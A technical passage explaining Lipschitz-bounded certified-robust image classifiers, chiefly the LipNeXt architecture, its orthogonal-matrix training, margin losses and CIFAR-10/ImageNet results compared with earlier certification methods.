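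‖W(x − y)‖₂² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖₂².

Such a layer preserves every distance, so a stack of them has a constant of exactly 1.

Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. The first is to penalise the difference between WᵀW and the identity, which keeps a matrix close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee that it is exactly orthogonal. The second is to use a formula that turns freely adjustable numbers into an orthogonal matrix, but the program has to evaluate the formula at every training step. The third is to change the optimiser so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

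#### One layer in full

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use that third option. The data in their network form a grid of positions with many channels, or values, at each position. One block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number for each position to all the channels there. This shifts any two inputs equally and leaves the distance between them unchanged.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
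3. Move one-sixteenth of the channels up by one position, one-sixteenth down, one-sixteenth to the left and one-sixteenth to the right. The rest stay where they are, and values pushed off one edge return at the opposite edge. This only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant to each channel.
5. Replace the values in three-quarters of the channels with their absolute values. This can't increase a distance, because |a| and |b| are never further apart than a and b.

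Step 3 is the only one that combines information from different positions. Without it, R and Rᵀ cancel out, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Moving every channel also lowers accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things were.

Most image networks combine neighbouring positions with convolutions, which take weighted sums over a small window. Hu and colleagues use shifts instead, and prove a theorem to explain why. It states that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its window has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. The theorem holds for windows that are small compared with the image, but fails for a window as wide as the image. For example, on a row of four pixels whose ends join up, the weights (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserve every distance.

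After the last block, the network replaces each channel with the ℓ2 length of its values over all positions. This step can't increase distances either. A final layer turns the results into logits, and the guarantee requires a limit on that layer as well.

#### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, so they stop being orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies them by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so each training step rotates the weights without stretching them, and they stay orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, A has 0 on its diagonal and −a and a elsewhere, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a.

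Calculating the exponential exactly is slow, so for the smallest steps Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2. In two dimensions, this approximation stretches every vector by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8. For a = 0.03 that is one part in ten million, but the errors accumulate and make the true Lipschitz constant larger than the assumed one. After each pass through the training data, the program therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

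Small errors in orthogonality matter more in a deep network. The largest LipNeXt networks have 32 blocks, each with three multiplications by orthogonal matrices. If every matrix stretched some vectors by 0.1%, the combined stretch could reach 1.001⁹⁶, or about 1.10, and the certified radii would be about 10% too large. Brau and colleagues point out that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the process.

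Similar errors have already produced false certificates. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference software for GloRo, an earlier method of this kind. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Developers can also replace power iteration, which underestimates a layer's norm if it stops early, with Gram iteration, which overestimates the norm if it stops early and so makes the certificates smaller but not false.

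#### Training for larger margins

When L is fixed, training can enlarge the certificates only by raising the margins. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a Lipschitz-bounded network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

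A simple loss for this purpose is

max(0, √2·ε − margin).

One training loss is zero once the network certifies the image at the target radius ε. For ε = 36/255, the required margin is 0.20. A smoother alternative subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, so the loss is low only if that logit exceeds every other by at least that much. LipNeXt uses EMMA, a variant that adjusts the subtraction for each rival class so that training concentrates on the closest rivals.

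With these losses, a larger margin for one image may mean a smaller one for a nearby image of another class, because slopes can't exceed the limit. Some methods therefore reduce the reward for images whose margins are already larger than necessary.

#### LipNeXt's results

The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, LiResNet and BRONet. "Generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model.

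| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, generated | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
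| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a similar size, LipNeXt certifies only slightly more CIFAR-10 images than BRONet. Its main advantage is that it kept improving up to two billion parameters, while earlier designs gained little from extra parameters. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding blocks beyond 64 brought no gain.

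Larger networks did not always certify more images. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius of 108/255, the 256-million-parameter network certified 43.3% of images, compared with 45.9% for the 64-million-parameter network. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, their largest CIFAR-10 network certified 55.8%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training data adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, each further five-point gain requires doubling the data again.

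### How much accuracy the guarantees cost

AD-CERT's students were less accurate on unmodified images than their adversarially trained teachers, by 9.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 6.7 points on TinyImageNet at 1/255. The TinyImageNet student had 40.06% accuracy on unmodified images and 28.19% certified accuracy. But the students could be verified, whereas the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images tested with each teacher. Ten images are too few to show that the teachers' certified accuracy was close to zero.

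Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too, so the loss is larger when compared with ordinary training. As a rough guide, standard residual networks trained without any defence reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. AD-CERT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 16 points lower at 2/255 and 41 points lower at 8/255. LipNeXt's is about 19 points lower on ImageNet at 36/255, but only 2 points lower on CIFAR-10 when it trains on generated images. These networks differ in size, design and training data, so the gaps don't precisely measure how much accuracy is lost to certification.

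LipNeXt's small loss on CIFAR-10 also reflects a modest guarantee. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 protects against changing every pixel value by about two-thirds of a brightness step. AD-CERT's smaller ℓ∞ radius covers changes of two steps. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, the same ℓ2 radius covers less than a tenth of a step per pixel value.

Randomised smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet photographs than LipNeXt against larger ℓ2 changes. At radius 1, the diffusion method from 2022 certified 54.3% of the images tested, and LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. But LipNeXt needs only one run per certificate instead of thousands, and its certificates have no sampling error.
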